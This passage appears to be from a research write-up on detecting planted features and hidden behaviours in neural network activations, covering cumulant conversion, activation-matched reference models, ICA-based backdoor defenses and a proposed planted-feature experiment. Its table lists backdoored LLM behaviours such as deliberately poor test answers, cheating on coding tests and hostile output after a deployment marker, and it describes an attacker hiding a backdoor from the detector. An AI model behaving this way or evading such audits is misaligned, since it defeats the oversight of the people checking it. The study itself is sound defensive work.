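Applying $\phi$ turns a difference in variance into a difference in mean, and a difference in skewness or kurtosis into a difference in variance. Suppose that $\alpha=0.5$ and that two groups have mean zero, variance 1 and equal kurtosis, but skewness $+1$ and $-1$. After one application, their means are still equal but their variances differ by 2. After a second, their means differ by 1.

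To test whether networks use this route, Fischer and colleagues created two classes of points with the same mean and covariance but opposite third-order cumulants. Small trained networks classified about 96% of the points correctly. They then replaced the networks with approximations that track only the statistics of each class. An approximation that used only the mean and covariance of the data performed at chance. Adding third-order cumulants at the first layer raised accuracy nearly to that of the trained networks, even though the later layers still tracked only means and covariances.

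This conversion may be less necessary for natural data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, networks reached about 94% accuracy. Networks trained on Gaussian samples matched to each digit's mean and covariance were only about 2.4 percentage points less accurate on the real test images.

This could explain why Mahalanobis distance kept up with more flexible scores on the quirky models, but nobody has tested this. The experiments used small, fully connected networks trained with squared error, not transformers. A simpler explanation is that Alice-like and Bob-like names already produce different average activations in the early layers. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could give both groups' activations the same mean and covariance at each layer, then check whether a classifier can still tell the groups apart. If it can in early layers but not in late ones, that would suggest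 the network had converted higher-order differences into lower-order ones.

Conversion also doesn't make a rare feature visible in population averages. If a feature raises the variance by 1%, the function above with $\alpha=0.5$ shifts the mean by only 0.005. The effect on the average is still proportional to the firing rate. Conversion would help mainly when the anomalous inputs form a group that differs from normal inputs as a whole.

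### Similarity among more than two inputs

Another recent result suggests that pairwise comparisons can miss changes in a network, though it concerns training rather than anomalous inputs. Roberts, Zapata-Carratalá and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Structures in Deep Learning*, extend the dot product from two vectors to $k$:

$$\sum_{i}\;x_i^{(1)}x_i^{(2)}\cdots x_i^{(k)} .$$

They applied it to an image classifier's outputs after replacing positive values with 1 and negative ones with 0. The product counts the classes that seem plausible for all $k$ images. They tracked the average count for groups of 2 to 12 images while training a ResNet18 and a very small vision transformer on two datasets. Around the time the networks began to overfit, the averages for larger groups rose sharply, but the pairwise average did not.

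However, "higher order" here means multiplying the same coordinate of several outputs, whereas a third-order joint cumulant multiplies three coordinates of one activation. If $m_i$ is the share of images for which class $i$ seems plausible, the average over all groups of $k$ images, allowing repeats, is $\sum_i m_i^k$, which contains no information beyond the first-order shares $m_i$. The average can still change by a larger factor when the groups are larger. If every share rose from 20% to 30%, the pairwise average would grow by a factor of 2.25 and the twelve-way average by a factor of about 130.

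There are too many groups to average over all of them, so the algorithm of Roberts and colleagues keeps the most similar groups and merges them. Its averages can therefore also depend on which classes seem plausible together, and the spikes may reflect real joint structure. Showing this would require a control with the same shares $m_i$ and no dependence between classes.

### A second network as the reference

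All the activation scores compared so far describe normal activations as a population. A different approach predicts what the activation should be for each input. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. For a new prompt, the score is the remaining difference between the two models, summed over layers:

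$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert .$$

Ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger for a hidden behavior, so the reference model has no chance to learn the behavior. The two models should then disagree when the trigger appears. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activations.

In the rare-feature model, accurate prediction could make a rare feature much easier to detect. Suppose the reference predicts each coordinate of a white 4,096-dimensional background with an error of 0.1 standard deviations. The squared residual then averages 41 on normal inputs, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. A feature of strength 10 that the reference has not learned adds about 100. This increase is barely noticeable in the original Mahalanobis distance, but it puts the squared residual about 110 standard deviations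 above its normal average.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 models with planted or suspected hidden behaviors. The table gives the directional score for six of them, in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Near misses resemble the trigger without meeting its conditions.

| Hidden behavior | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Villain's quotes for obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
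| Political slant for federal policy staff | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Hostile output after a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Deliberately poor test answers | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek-7B | 0.9 | −0.3 |

An auditor would not know the trigger, so in a second test the researchers ranked 518 groups of ordinary and trigger-related prompts. The rankings for all eight backdoored models were better than random, because prompts on related subjects also scored highly. For the Harry Potter model, a group of prompts that only mentioned the books scored about six standard deviations above average. But the researchers had added some trigger-related groups, and one language model both wrote the prompts and judged their relevance.

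The method needs a clean model similar enough to the suspect model, and it can't lead an auditor to an arbitrary password that has no related prompts. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Only one backdoor was tested with an attacker who knew about the method, and hiding its signal also made it unreliable. At the strongest setting, the related group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of its triggers. The main results compare the rankings with random order, not with Mahalanobis distance or ICA, so they don't show how much the second network adds.

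### ICA as a preprocessing step

A literature search found no published test that compares ICA or cumulant scores with covariance-based scores on planted behavior in a language model. Several backdoor studies use ICA, but in ways that do not isolate its higher-order part.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) introduces the Activation Clustering defense, which reduces the dimension of the activations and then clusters them with $k$-means. It reports that ICA worked better than PCA for the first step. If ICA keeps the top principal components and whitens them before rotating, as standard software does, the rotation doesn't change the optimal clusters, because $k$-means depends only on distances and rotation preserves them. Any advantage over unwhitened PCA would then come from rescaling the components, which uses only the covariance.

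Clustering also has trouble with small groups. *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022) tests activation clustering on an attack that leaves the labels correct. With 5% of the data poisoned, the method found 84% of the planted examples and flagged almost no clean ones. With 2% poisoned, which is still 200 times the firing rate in the running example, it found all the planted examples but also flagged 45% of the clean ones, apparently because the two clusters mostly divided the clean data.

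*TEN-GUARD* (2024) and *Advancing Security in AI Systems* (2024) use independent vector analysis, which extends ICA to several datasets at once. They test whether a whole model contains a backdoor, not whether an input is anomalous. Both first apply PCA and keep enough components to preserve 90% of the variance, which could discard a rare feature. Independent vector analysis also combines second-order and higher-order statistics, so good results would not show which kind was responsible.

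### The missing experiment

A direct test would plant features with known directions, firing rates and strengths in a language model, which the add-ons of De Schamphelaere and colleagues could do. Researchers would vary the firing rate $p$ from perhaps one in 100 to one in 100,000 and the strength $a$ from 3 to 20 background standard deviations, and would need to place features along both high-variance and low-variance directions. Some features should be common enough that PCA ought to find them, so that researchers can tell a failure of ICA from a failure of the whole setup.

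A model with 512-dimensional activations, such as Pythia-70M, would be a good place to start. With a million activations, $p=1/10{,}000$ and $a=10$, the theory predicts that PCA would miss the feature but kurtosis could reveal it. The feature adds about 0.01 to the variance, which is below PCA's threshold of 0.023, while its excess kurtosis of 0.98 is above the noise floor of 0.26. FastICA could still fail from a random start, so the search should also start from stored activations.

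The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the data by document into a search set, a trusted set and a test set. The search and test sets contain the planted feature, and the trusted set does not.
2. Give every method the same search and trusted activations. The methods should include Mahalanobis distance with and without shrinkage, quantum entropy, LOF, an SAE count and ICA.
3. Measure how closely each direction-finding method recovers the planted direction, without yet scoring any inputs.
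4. Use separate trusted documents to set each detector's threshold at the same false-alarm rate, then measure the share of firings it catches in the test set.
5. Repeat with different planted directions and random starts.

If detectors are fit on different data, a baseline can lose for reasons unrelated to the statistics it uses. For example, *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a Mahalanobis baseline that takes its mean from safe examples but its covariance from the full training pool. If the pool includes unsafe examples, they add variance to the covariance estimate, which lowers the scores of similar inputs.

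The most informative control would replace ICA's rotation with a random one, keeping the same whitening, number of components and calibration. The two versions would differ only in the rotation, so any consistent advantage for ICA would have to come from the non-Gaussian structure it used to choose its directions. Comparing both with a detector that is given the planted direction would show how much either could improve.

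In the Gaussian model with 512 dimensions, Mahalanobis distance would catch about 72% of firings at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only about 23% at one in 10,000. A detector that had found the direction would catch nearly all of them at either rate, even after correcting for 512 components. With a million normal test activations, the lower rate would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate that rate to within about 10%. A real experiment would need more activations because tokens from the same document are not independent.

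Planted vectors would test whether the methods can find a feature of known rarity, but a behavior learned in training might not lie along a single direction. A second round of tests could use backdoors added by fine-tuning and vary how often the trigger appears in the search data. Researchers would still know which inputs contained the trigger, even without knowing the direction in advance, so they could compare the detectors at the same false-alarm rates.
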